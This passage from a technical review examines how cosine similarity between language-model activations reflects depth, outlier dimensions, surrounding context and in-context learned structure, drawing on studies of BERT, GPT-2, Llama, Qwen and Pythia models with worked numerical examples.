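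A few large numbers can also determine the score almost by themselves. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied this in four models of that period with 768 numbers per activation. The cosine between two vectors u and v is a sum with one term for each position i in the vectors:

contribution of i = uᵢ vᵢ / (|u| |v|)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. They then removed the positions that contributed most and checked how well the remaining ones explained the variation in the original cosines.

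| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the top position | Variation explained without the top position | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT, removing one position out of 768 almost completely changed which pairs were similar. At layer 0, the same change explained at least 99% of the variation in every model except RoBERTa, where it explained 81%.

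A large number that is the same in every activation only raises the random-pair baseline, but one that varies can reverse the order of the scores. For example, we can add one number to the toy activations, whose other parts have a squared length of 10, and set it to 10 in some activations and 2 in others. Two activations that share only the value 10 have a cosine of 100/110, or 0.91. Two that agree completely in form, meaning and prediction, but have the values 10 and 2, score lower, with a cosine of 30/√(110 × 14), or 0.76.

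Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant numbers were strongly associated with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. A high score could therefore mean that two tokens come at similar positions, which is not among the three kinds of likeness in the common account. When the researchers set each number to zero, the numbers that dominated the cosine were not the ones that changed the model's predictions most.

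To correct for this, they standardized the activations by subtracting the average at each position and dividing by the standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with people's ratings of how similar words are. Before standardizing, later layers had seemed to represent word similarity much worse than earlier ones. That difference largely disappeared afterward, so some of the apparent change with depth had come from the measure itself.

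Newer models have the same problem. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, has very large numbers in its middle layers. When Llama 2 processed a text once, standardizing also made the best layer for word sense a deeper one. The depth at which meaning seems strongest can therefore depend on how the experimenter prepares the activations.

### Whether the order is the same everywhere

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 web texts, took the activation at the last token after every layer, and used cosine to find each text's ten nearest neighbours. For layer f of one model and layer g of another, they calculated

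overlap(f, g) = average over all texts x of |N_f(x) ∩ N_g(x)| / 10

where N_f(x) is the set of the ten nearest neighbours of x at layer f. The comparison works even when the two models have activations of different lengths. Random lists of neighbours would have an overlap of 10/2,047, or about 0.5%.

One of the texts announced a training series for ice climbing. The table shows how many of its ten neighbours were the same at two layers.

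| Layers | Neighbours in common |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B layer 10 and Gemma 2 9B layer 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B layer 30 and Gemma 2 9B layer 40 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B layer 10 and layer 30 | 0 |

Two models from different companies thus shared most of the neighbours, while two layers of the same model shared none. But the neighbours shared at the earlier pair of layers had little to do with climbing. They included a news story about criminal charges and a quiz about a baking programme. Many ended with some version of "Follow ... on Twitter", and Wolfram and Schein suggest that mentions of Twitter may have dominated both layers.

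Under the common account, a high score at Gemma's layer 20, almost halfway through the network, should indicate shared meaning. But a line asking readers to follow someone mainly identifies the kind of web page the text comes from, and the account has no category for that. The activations came from the last token, so the shared closing words and whatever usually follows them may also have contributed to the score. Wolfram and Schein found no such common feature among the neighbours at the later pair of layers.

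The broader pattern held for all 276 pairs of models. When the overlaps for each pair were arranged in a grid, with one model's layers along each side, the average overlap was higher near the diagonal, where the layers have similar relative depths, than elsewhere. A simple t-test gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it treats every cell as independent. Cells in the same row share a layer, and adjacent layers share much of their running sum.

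A stricter test used 100,000 scrambled versions of each grid, made by randomly recombining overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells. The scrambled grids keep the similarity between adjacent cells but lose the overall pattern. The largest p-value was 0.0048, or 0.015 with blocks of 10 × 10, so the pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. This is good evidence that models go through a similar sequence of neighbour relationships on web text. It doesn't show which properties of the texts produce those relationships, because two models could agree at a given depth whether both group texts by meaning or by closing lines.

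The depths also correspond only approximately. Llama's layer 10 is 31% of the way through the network, while Gemma's layer 20 is 48%. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, with the 32-layer Mistral 7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, but the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in Mistral. Layer 15 is 19% of the way through the larger model and 47% through the smaller one.

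Models with the same number of layers can also differ. In OPT, one of the five models in Cheng and colleagues' study, the high-dimensional phase ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Probes for sentence length stayed fairly accurate until that phase, whereas in the other models they usually got worse much earlier. Across the five models and three collections of text, an earlier phase was correlated with better next-token prediction. Cheng and Antonello found that training compresses the first phase of processing into fewer layers, so the same change can occur at different depths in different versions of one model.

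Wolfram and Schein repeated their comparison with other kinds of input.

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | Layers at similar depths matched, as with web text |
| English texts in one model and German translations in the other | Layers at similar depths matched only weakly, and the middle layers were more alike than the others |
| Random strings of 100 characters | Depth didn't determine which layers matched; early and late layers resembled each other, while middle layers differed between models |
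| Prompts that test instruction following, in Gemma 2 9B before and after instruction training | Late layers were much less alike, although the two versions had matched at every depth on web text |

With random strings, early and late layers mostly grouped items that ended in the same characters, such as "Uc". If we went by depth alone, we would conclude that the late-layer activations were similar because the model expected the same continuation. This may be partly right, if the model's prediction depends on the last few characters, but the shared characters themselves explain the result equally well. All 24 models predict the next token, so the results don't extend to masked models, whose top layers recover the current token.

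In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) found weaker agreement between model families. They clustered the activations of individual tokens at each layer and checked whether two layers put the same tokens together. Qwen3 models of different sizes agreed strongly at similar relative depths. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B agreed much less, although similar depths still matched slightly better than others. This is compatible with Wolfram and Schein's result, because their test shows only that layers at similar depths match better than other layers, not that they match closely.

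Specht and colleagues also tested English sentences and their Mandarin translations. In the Llama and Qwen models, translations shared more clusters than randomly paired sentences did, and the difference was largest in the first quarter of the network. Anyone who looked for shared meaning only in the middle layers would miss this peak. However, some of the shared clusters may reflect punctuation or sentence structure, and many had no label showing what they represented.

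### When depth influences the labels

Researchers can also accidentally build the common account into their evidence. The study by Specht and colleagues illustrates this risk, although its main comparisons avoid it. They had a language model name each cluster from a prompt containing the cluster's most frequent tokens, examples of the text before those tokens, and the next tokens that the full model most often predicted.

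The prompt also gave the layer's depth and instructions for using the predicted tokens. For layers below 40% depth, the labeller was to treat the tokens as a secondary signal. For layers between 40% and 69%, the prompt described them as moderately informative. For layers at 70% or deeper, the instruction was to "weight them heavily when labelling".

Suppose the same cluster, containing "San" and "Los" with predicted next tokens "Francisco" and "Angeles", appears at 30% and at 80% of the depth. The labeller might call the early cluster "beginnings of place names" and the late one "words before city names". If we then counted the labels that refer to what comes next, we would find more in late layers even though the clusters were identical, because the count would reproduce an assumption in the prompt.

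Specht and colleagues didn't use the names to form clusters or compare layers. For their statistics, they used a separate prompt that withheld both the names and the depth, in which they asked whether the tokens and preceding text, the predicted next tokens, or both best explained each cluster.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 9,398 | 11,496 |
| Tokens and preceding text | 93.4% | 96.3% |
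| Both | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Predicted next tokens alone | 0% | 0% |

In the two models, the share of clusters in the "both" category rose towards the last layers, which agrees with the common account. But even in those layers, the labeller never judged that predictions alone best explained a cluster.

The same prompt was also used to classify each cluster as mainly semantic or mainly syntactic. The syntactic category covered grammar, word form and punctuation. Across all layers of Llama, 45.7% of clusters were semantic and 45.1% were syntactic. In Qwen3 8B, syntactic clusters remained common through the first two-thirds of the network, including the middle layers, where meaning should dominate according to the common account. Mixed clusters became more common after that.

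This second prompt may have made predictions seem less important than they are. At every layer, it included a warning that the predicted tokens were "auxiliary evidence" and not a direct readout of the activations. That warning is sensible for an intermediate layer, but the model computes its predictions directly from the last activation. The labeller also saw up to 20 input tokens and four passages of text, compared with ten predicted tokens. More than half of the tokens at a typical layer belonged to no cluster. A fairer test would give the labeller similar amounts of evidence about inputs and predictions at every depth, without telling it which to favour.

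## How the surrounding sentence changes what two occurrences share

At a given layer, one pair of occurrences of "lamb" can have similar activations while another pair doesn't, because attention brings information from the surrounding text into each occurrence's activation. Depth can't explain the difference, since all the words in a text pass through the same layers.

### How attention brings in context

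Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. From the activation at each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it multiplies the query at i by the key at each position j and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is how many numbers a query or key contains, and the sum runs over all the positions m that the head can use. The head then forms a weighted sum of the values:

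update_i = Σ a_ij v_j

After a further linear step, the layer adds this update to the activation at position i.

We can see the effect by comparing "river bank" with "savings bank". Suppose that "bank" starts from an input vector of length 1 and that a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the preceding word and 0.4 to "bank" itself. Suppose also that the values for the three words have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the input vector. The two activations at "bank" then have in common the input vector and 0.4 of the value for "bank", so their cosine is

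(1 + 0.4²) / (1 + 0.4² + 0.6²) = 1.16/1.52 = 0.76

If the head gave a weight of 0.1 to the preceding word and 0.9 to "bank", the cosine would be 1.81/1.82, or 0.995. How much the same two sentences separate the occurrences therefore depends on the attention weights. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the changed activations, so the difference can grow with depth.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, searched Pythia models for attention heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. They used pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where the adjective determines whether the lamb is food or an animal. In the 14-million-parameter model, one head in the third layer gave the adjective an average attention weight of 0.76. But in phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", that head gave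 most of its weight to "of", so it mainly attends to the preceding word. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the adjective in both arrangements.

To test whether these heads matter, Rivière and Trott disabled the weights that compute their queries and keys, then checked how well the cosines between occurrences still matched people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In the smaller model, disabling the heads that favoured the deciding word removed about 21 percentage points more of the original match than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, the difference was very small and disappeared at the last layer. Several of that model's 384 heads may do the same job.

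### Which words can affect an activation

In a left-to-right model, an attention head can use only the current position and earlier ones. The queries, keys and values for "The bank" are therefore the same at the first layer in "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed". They are then also the same at every later layer, so the difference in sense can't be detected at "bank".

| Pair of texts | Left-to-right model, at "bank" | Masked model, at "bank" | Left-to-right model, at the last word |
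|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed" | Identical | Can differ | Can differ, but the last words differ too |
| "The river bank was closed" and "The savings bank was closed" | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ, and the last words are the same |

The second pair puts the deciding word first. Reading the activation at the end of the sentence works in principle too, but that activation also reflects the last word and the expected continuation. If both sentences end in "closed", the last word is the same, but the expected continuations may still differ.

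Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this limit with five-word sentences in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*. They trained probes to detect whether the subject or object was animate, using the last-layer activation at each word. The probes did well at every word in BERT, but in a small Llama model they did badly at words before the noun in question.

They also tested versions of Llama trained further with attention in both directions. The probes could then detect the property at earlier words, but their accuracy at later words declined with distance from the noun, unlike in the original model. Another round of training, which makes vectors for matching texts more alike, largely prevented this decline.

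Zhu Liu and colleagues gave Llama 2 the text twice, which avoids retraining. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) tests this repetition with sentences that share an opening and then continue differently. In the second copy, the average activations over the opening alone differed enough for cosine similarity to distinguish matching continuations from others.

### How alike the occurrences of one word are

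Ethayarajh made the first well-known measurements of how far context separates occurrences, using BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, a 2018 model that processes text in both directions without attention. He defined two scores for each layer:

self-similarity of a word = average of cos(x_j, x_k) over all pairs of its occurrences

within-sentence similarity = average of cos(x_i, x̄) over the words of a sentence

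In the second formula, x̄ is the average activation across all the words in the sentence. He subtracted the random-pair baseline from both scores. In GPT-2, this baseline was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 at layer 12.

| Model | Self-similarity with depth | Within-sentence similarity with depth |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Falls | Rises |
| BERT | Falls | Mostly falls, but stays above the baseline |
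| GPT-2 | Falls almost to zero | Close to the baseline in most layers |

Occurrences of the same word became less alike with depth in all three models. But in ELMo, words in the same sentence became more alike, as if each took on something common to the whole sentence. In BERT, words in the same sentence became less alike, even though the sentence still changed their representations.

The exact values are hard to interpret because a baseline near 1 prevents the corrected score from rising much above zero. GPT-2's result at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that context has changed the words almost completely. The fall in the layers where the baseline stayed near 0.6 is more informative.

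The within-sentence score has a different problem, because it compares each word with an average that includes the word itself. Ten perpendicular vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0 with each other and 0.32 with their average. The corrected scores for BERT and ELMo were above 0.20 in all but one layer, but scores that high could arise even if words in the same sentence were no more alike than random words.

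Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarity scores, although they don't have several clearly different senses as "bank" does. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in affects its activations more than the number of senses it has. The model's prediction of the next word may also contribute, since almost any noun can follow "the".

### What newer models show

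In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested whether occurrences of a word still cluster in Qwen3 8B, a left-to-right model with 36 layers. They took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia, cut each off at a noun in the last sentence, and used the activation at that noun. The collections had 10,000 passages each and ranged from many occurrences of a few nouns to a few occurrences of many nouns. For each occurrence, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were occurrences of the same noun.

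In the early and middle layers, almost all of an occurrence's nearest neighbours were occurrences of the same noun. In collections with many different nouns, that share fell to about 20% to 40% by the last layer, still far above the chance rate of about 0.1% for 1,000 equally frequent nouns. This drop agrees with the fall in self-similarity in the older models. A high baseline similarity can't explain the drop, because the baseline doesn't affect neighbour counts.

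Two occurrences of a noun usually share a sense as well as a form, so the same-word neighbours in the middle layers don't show that form outweighs meaning there. We would expect the fall in the late layers if those layers shift towards predicting the next token, since the same noun can have different likely continuations in different passages.

The random-pair baseline still differs greatly between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between the last tokens of different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change across layers. In models trained on code, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found baselines of 0.74 to 0.97 for CodeLlama and 0.94 to 0.98 for StarEncoder, depending on the layer. A cosine of 0.8 between two occurrences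 of "lamb" would therefore be high in the Llama and Mistral models but unremarkable in the Pythia model.

*Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) finds that the strongest effect of context on ambiguous words in BERT can shift between lower and upper layers as the length of the context changes. The paper warns against applying a result about layers to words in other positions or to texts of other lengths.

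### Four ways a sentence can change a word's activation

*How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) changes only the start of a passage and compares a later token's activations before and after the change, correcting for the baseline. Any drop in similarity must come from the changed text, but it doesn't show whether that text changed the later word's sense or something else about it.

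| What the context changes | Example pair | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb" | The change is larger for "lamb" than for a word with one sense in the same two sentences |
| Topic | "The vet saw the lamb" and "The poet saw the lamb" | Other nouns in the same place change in the same direction |
| Grammatical role | "They like the walk" and "They like to walk" | Other words used as both noun and verb change in the same direction |
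| Expected continuation | "We fed both the lamb" and "We fed only the lamb" | The next-token probabilities differ, and "both the goat" moves closer to "both the lamb" |

"Marinated" introduces the topic of cooking as well as selecting the meat sense of "lamb", so the first pair needs a control. Rivière and Trott propose comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", since "pork" always means meat. If replacing "marinated" with "friendly" changed the activations for both nouns equally, the adjective's general effect would explain the change. Any additional change for "lamb" would be evidence of a change in sense.

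In the last pair, "both" makes "and" a likely next word, while "only" makes a full stop more likely. In each sentence, the lamb is a live animal that someone feeds. If the common account is right, the two occurrences should be fairly similar in the middle layers and diverge near the last layer. A word's position can also change its activation, for example between "The lamb slept" and "Late last night the lamb slept", so the pairs in the table keep the word in the same place.

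Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the effect of grammatical role in three Pythia models and three OPT models. They chose 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. For each word i in each class c, they averaged the activations over its occurrences and split the average into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

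Here μ is the average over everything, α(i) is what the word adds in both classes, β(c) is what the class adds to every word, and γ(i, c) is specific to one word in one class. For example, suppose one number in the activation averages 5 for "walk" as a noun, 9 for "walk" as a verb, and 3 for "run" in both classes. The overall average is 5, "walk" adds 2, and the verb class adds 1, so these three terms predict 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so γ is 1.

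At the last layer, the word itself accounted for 19 to 38% of the variation between activations, its class for 1 to 3%, and the part specific to that word in that class for 2 to 8%. The remaining 56 to 72% depended on the context. The two class-related parts were small at layer 0 and grew with depth, as we would expect if attention supplies information about the word's role.

Such shares can be converted into cosine similarities. Suppose they are 30% for the word, 2% for the class, 6% for the word in that class and 62% for the context, and that the context parts of different occurrences are unrelated. Two occurrences of "walk" as a verb then have an average cosine of about 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.38. With only two classes, the class-related parts of a noun and a verb point in opposite directions, so "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb have an average cosine of about 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.06 =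 0.22. Grammatical role therefore has a visible effect, but a smaller one than the word itself.

These figures apply after removing the common component and rescaling the dominant numbers, as Houghton and colleagues did, so raw cosines could be quite different. The part specific to a word in a class may also include a difference in sense, since "a play" and "to play" differ in more than grammar. The context share, which is the largest, combines topic, expected continuation and any differences in sense within a class, and the decomposition doesn't show how much each contributes.

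### Ambiguous words and human judgements

People can judge whether two uses of a word are related without regard to topic or likely continuation, so their ratings can be used as a standard for measuring the effect of sense. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) provides such ratings for 112 ambiguous English words. Each word appears in four sentences, two for each meaning, and usually only one word changes between them. The sentences for "bat", for example, mention a fruit bat, a furry bat, a wooden bat and a baseball bat. Seventy-seven students rated pairs of sentences from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning).

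| Pair | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Same meaning, such as "fruit bat" and "furry bat" | 4 |
| Different but related meanings, such as "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" | 2 |
| Unrelated meanings, such as "furry bat" and "wooden bat" | 0 |

In BERT and ELMo, activations were closer for pairs with the same meaning than for pairs with different meanings, but their closeness didn't reliably distinguish related meanings from unrelated ones. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and the ratings was 0.58 for BERT and 0.53 for ELMo, compared with 0.79 between one person's ratings and everyone else's. Together, the two models' cosines explained 37% of the variation in the ratings. The three categories in the table explained 66%, and adding the cosines raised this only to 71%.

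Compared with people's judgments, cosine similarity underestimated how related uses with the same meaning were and overestimated how related uses with unrelated meanings were. Trott and Bergen suggest that people use rough categories of meaning, which shrink differences within a category and exaggerate differences between categories. The same pattern could also arise because an activation mixes several properties. "Fruit bat" and "furry bat" have different surroundings, which lowers their cosine, while "furry bat" and "wooden bat" share a word form, which raises theirs.

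Larger models came closer to the ratings. Rivière and Trott tested Pythia on the 504 pairs whose ambiguous word is a noun. They left out the verbs because the words that settle a verb's meaning come after it, as in "broke the promise". At each model's best layer, cosine similarity explained 15% of the variation in ratings for the smallest model, 52% for the 410-million-parameter model and 60% for the best model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The comparable figure for people was 64%. The models' figures may be slightly too high because the best layer was chosen after seeing the results.

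The third layer separated word senses best in the smallest model, but the last layer did so in the 410-million-parameter model. The larger model's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers no longer represent meaning, although a late activation could separate the senses through its predictions, since "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" probably have different likely continuations.

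Recent models also show context selecting between meanings in a test that doesn't compare occurrences directly. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, started with lists of words for concepts such as animals and emotions. They gave each word to the model on its own and recorded which numbers in the activation tended to be positive or negative for that concept. An activation's score for the concept is the share of these numbers that have the expected sign:

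score = (numbers with the expected sign) / (numbers selected for the concept)

They then took ambiguous words whose senses belong to different concepts and scored each word in both kinds of context. For instance, the animal score for "bat" should be higher in a sentence about a cave than in one about baseball. In all four models, the score was higher in the matching context more often than the 50% expected by chance, in 69 to 83% of cases. Each model had only 40 to 70 cases, so the differences between models could easily be due to luck.

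The test doesn't separate the word's sense from the sentence's topic. A sentence about a cave might raise the animal score of any noun in it, including an unambiguous one such as "torch". Scoring "torch" in the same two sentences would show how much of the increase is specific to "bat".

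## How instructions and long prompts rearrange similarity

Context can select one of a word's existing meanings, as "marinated" does for "lamb", but it can also add a new one. If a prompt introduces a new product called Strawberry, the word gains a use that it may never have had in the training data. A long prompt can also relate familiar words to each other in new ways, and attention then carries those relations into the words' activations.

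### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid, so a word's neighbours had nothing to do with its meaning. They took random walks on the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right, and listed the words in the order visited. Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model, received only this list, which might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". To continue the list correctly, the model had to predict a word next to the last one on the grid.

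The team averaged each word's activations over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, starting with the direction of greatest variation. They plotted the first two components to get a flat map of the words. As the prompt grew longer, the map at layer 26 came to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The team found similar results with a ring and a honeycomb, and in other Llama and Gemma models.

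For the ring, the prompt consisted of random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. "Apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of the ring. At layer 6 they were still close together on the map, as their usual meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides. The separation became clearer as the prompt grew longer. The similarity of the two words therefore depends on both the layer and how much of the prompt the model has processed.

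To measure how well the activations match a graph (a set of items with links between some of them), Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij |h_i − h_j|²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each pair of neighbours twice, once in each order. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations.

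As an example, we can link "apple" to "sand" and "sand" to "math", and give each word an activation of just one number.

| | Apple | Sand | Math | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the walk | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 × (16 + 9) = 50 |
| After the walk | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 × (4 + 4) = 16 |
| All the same | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

After the walk, the linked words are closer overall, and the unlinked words "apple" and "math" are further apart. The last row shows that low energy alone isn't enough, because it can also mean that all the words have become alike. Park and colleagues ruled this out by checking that the words stayed distinct on the map and repeating the measurement on standardized activations.

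The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. They also compared the model's accuracy with what it would achieve by copying a neighbour perfectly after seeing it once, or after seeing it twice. The model's accuracy rose slowly and then faster, which matched neither case. This rules out only two simple kinds of copying, since a model could also become gradually more confident in what it copies.

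### When the words already have an order

Days of the week form a ring in the activations of language models. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days, placed them on a new ring and gave a model pairs of neighbouring days from that ring. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the usual order, while the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted the next day according to the new order.

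The cosine between two days can therefore mainly reflect the old order while the predictions follow the new one. Suppose the new order is Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. Suppose also that, after removing the common component, the usual ring accounts for three-quarters of each activation's squared length and the new ring for one quarter. On a ring of seven, the cosine is 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart. Weighting the two rings gives

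Monday and Tuesday: 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × (−0.90) = 0.24

Monday and Wednesday: 0.75 × (−0.22) + 0.25 × 0.62 = −0.01

Tuesday is closer to Monday than Wednesday is, even though Wednesday is Monday's neighbour in the prompt. The contrast with "apple" and "orange" suggests that a prompt overrides some learned relations more easily than others, and that strong relations can still be visible two-thirds of the way through the network.

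### Whether the map comes from mixing in neighbours

The grid could appear without the model working out any overall arrangement. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes that two kinds of attention head explain the results. A previous-token head brings information about the preceding word into the current position. An induction head then finds places where the current word appeared before and attends to the word that followed. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model becomes more likely to predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. On a random walk, a word copied in this way is always a valid next word.

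Arditi repeated the grid experiment and set the outputs of selected heads to zero. The model has 1,024 heads.

| Heads removed | Probability given to valid words | Grid visible on the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | Yes |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 30% | No |

Removing 32 other heads, chosen at random, reduced the figure only to about 85%. So the heads that copy the next word matter for the predictions but not for the grid, while previous-token heads matter for both.

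Arditi argues that the grid appears because each word's activation includes some information about the word before it, which on a walk is always a neighbour. Averaging a word's activations over many occurrences therefore gives the word's own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors. To test this, he assigned each of the 16 words a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. The random vectors showed no pattern on a map, but the grid appeared after this single step.

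A ring of ten words shows how this mixing affects cosine similarity. Each word starts with a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, to which we add the average of its two neighbours' vectors. Its squared length becomes 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Two neighbours each contain the other's original vector with a weight of ½, so their dot product is ½ + ½ = 1 and their cosine similarity is 1/1.5, or 0.67. For comparison, the last column is calculated as if an activation contained only the next words the model expects, which are also the two neighbours.

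| Steps apart on the ring | Own word and its neighbours | Expected next words only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbours on the ring or on a grid have no expected next word in common, but words two steps apart do. The map at layer 26 still places neighbours together, and Park and colleagues saw the grid even at the last layer in other models. Neighbours would not be the most similar pairs if late layers grouped words only by expected next word, so late activations still reflect the current word and its surroundings. However, a map of two components could miss grouping by expected next word in the other directions.

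Mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears only after a long prompt. Previous-token heads work from the start, and Park and colleagues always averaged over the same number of recent tokens, so longer prompts didn't give them more occurrences to average. Arditi acknowledges this gap and concedes that real heads transform the information they copy instead of just adding it.

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how the arrangement forms. It attributes the grid's squeezed edges mainly to the way attention reweights the links between words. Park and colleagues had instead pointed out that the walk visits the outer words less often.

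Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a wider sense of structure both contribute. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. When the grid and ring used the same 16 words in equal proportions, both arrangements appeared in perpendicular sets of directions in the activations. The perpendicularity isn't strong evidence in itself, because principal components are always perpendicular.

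They also took the activation at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never occurred together in the ring prompt. But the inserted activation could contain predictions that the model had already made by copying from the grid prompt.

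A better test used the average difference between grid and ring activations as a single direction for all words. Adding this direction to new ring prompts produced about 45% of the full shift towards grid predictions, while random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that a general signal for the type of graph influences predictions, though adding the direction had much less effect on links absent from the prompt. The evidence comes from only one model. The team's normalized energy, which should fall as the fit improves, also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew.

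### Whether the model uses the new arrangement

Even if activations match the grid, the model may not use that match to make predictions. Park and colleagues tested this by changing the activation at the last word so that its first few principal components matched the average for a different word. If the model uses these components as a position on the map, it should predict neighbours of the other word. The table shows how often its top prediction was one of those neighbours.

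| Change to the activation | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |

The components therefore affect the predictions, but Park and colleagues describe the effect as partial and the experiment as preliminary. The experiment also doesn't rule out copying, because the change may make the current word resemble the other word to later heads, which then copy what followed that other word.

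In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the arrangement later in the same prompt. They call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if it doesn't. They first confirmed that the arrangement of activations came to match grids and lines in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B.

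The models then received each walk in two ways. When the walk began the model's own response, the models usually continued it with a valid word. When the walk was in the user's message and the models had to answer after a few formatting tokens, they did much worse. The activations matched the arrangement about equally well in both cases, so a poorer match can't explain the difference.

In a second task, the prompt gave a walk and then examples of a rule such as "move two places down the grid", shown only as pairs of words. On the 4 × 4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time at best. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. The activations of the same words also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. A similarity that a prompt creates can therefore weaken later in that prompt, so it is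 important to compare occurrences from the same part of the prompt.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better on lines in 2025 but still did badly on grids. Researchers outside the companies can't inspect these models' activations, so they can't tell from the scores whether the activations contained the arrangement.

### Different words that share a concept

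A prompt can also draw attention to something that its words already have in common. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, studied this with lists of four words from one category, such as birds, sports or prime numbers. They took the activation at the last word and subtracted the activation for the same word without the rest of the list:

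displacement = h(word after the list) − h(word alone)

They also subtracted the average displacement over many lists to remove changes that any list would cause. The subtraction removes most of what comes from the last word itself, so two lists of sports can have similar displacements even if they share no words.

As the lists grew, the displacements for each category often settled on one direction. For sports, lists that began with typical examples reached that direction quickly, while lists that began with less typical ones needed several words. A single list also captured some of the relations between categories. Similarities among the displacements had a rank correlation of 0.42 with similarities among vectors built from each category's full set of words.

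The team could predict much of a displacement by applying one linear transformation to the average of the list's input vectors. The transformation stretches some directions more than others, and it also worked for categories the team had left out when fitting it. This suggests that the model has learned which properties are generally useful for finding what words have in common. In Tversky's theory, other items make shared features more prominent, and the transformation may be a model's counterpart to that effect.

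Word order also had a large effect. When the team shuffled a list, the cosine between its old and new displacements averaged at most about 0.6, so two prompts with the same words can shift activations in noticeably different directions.

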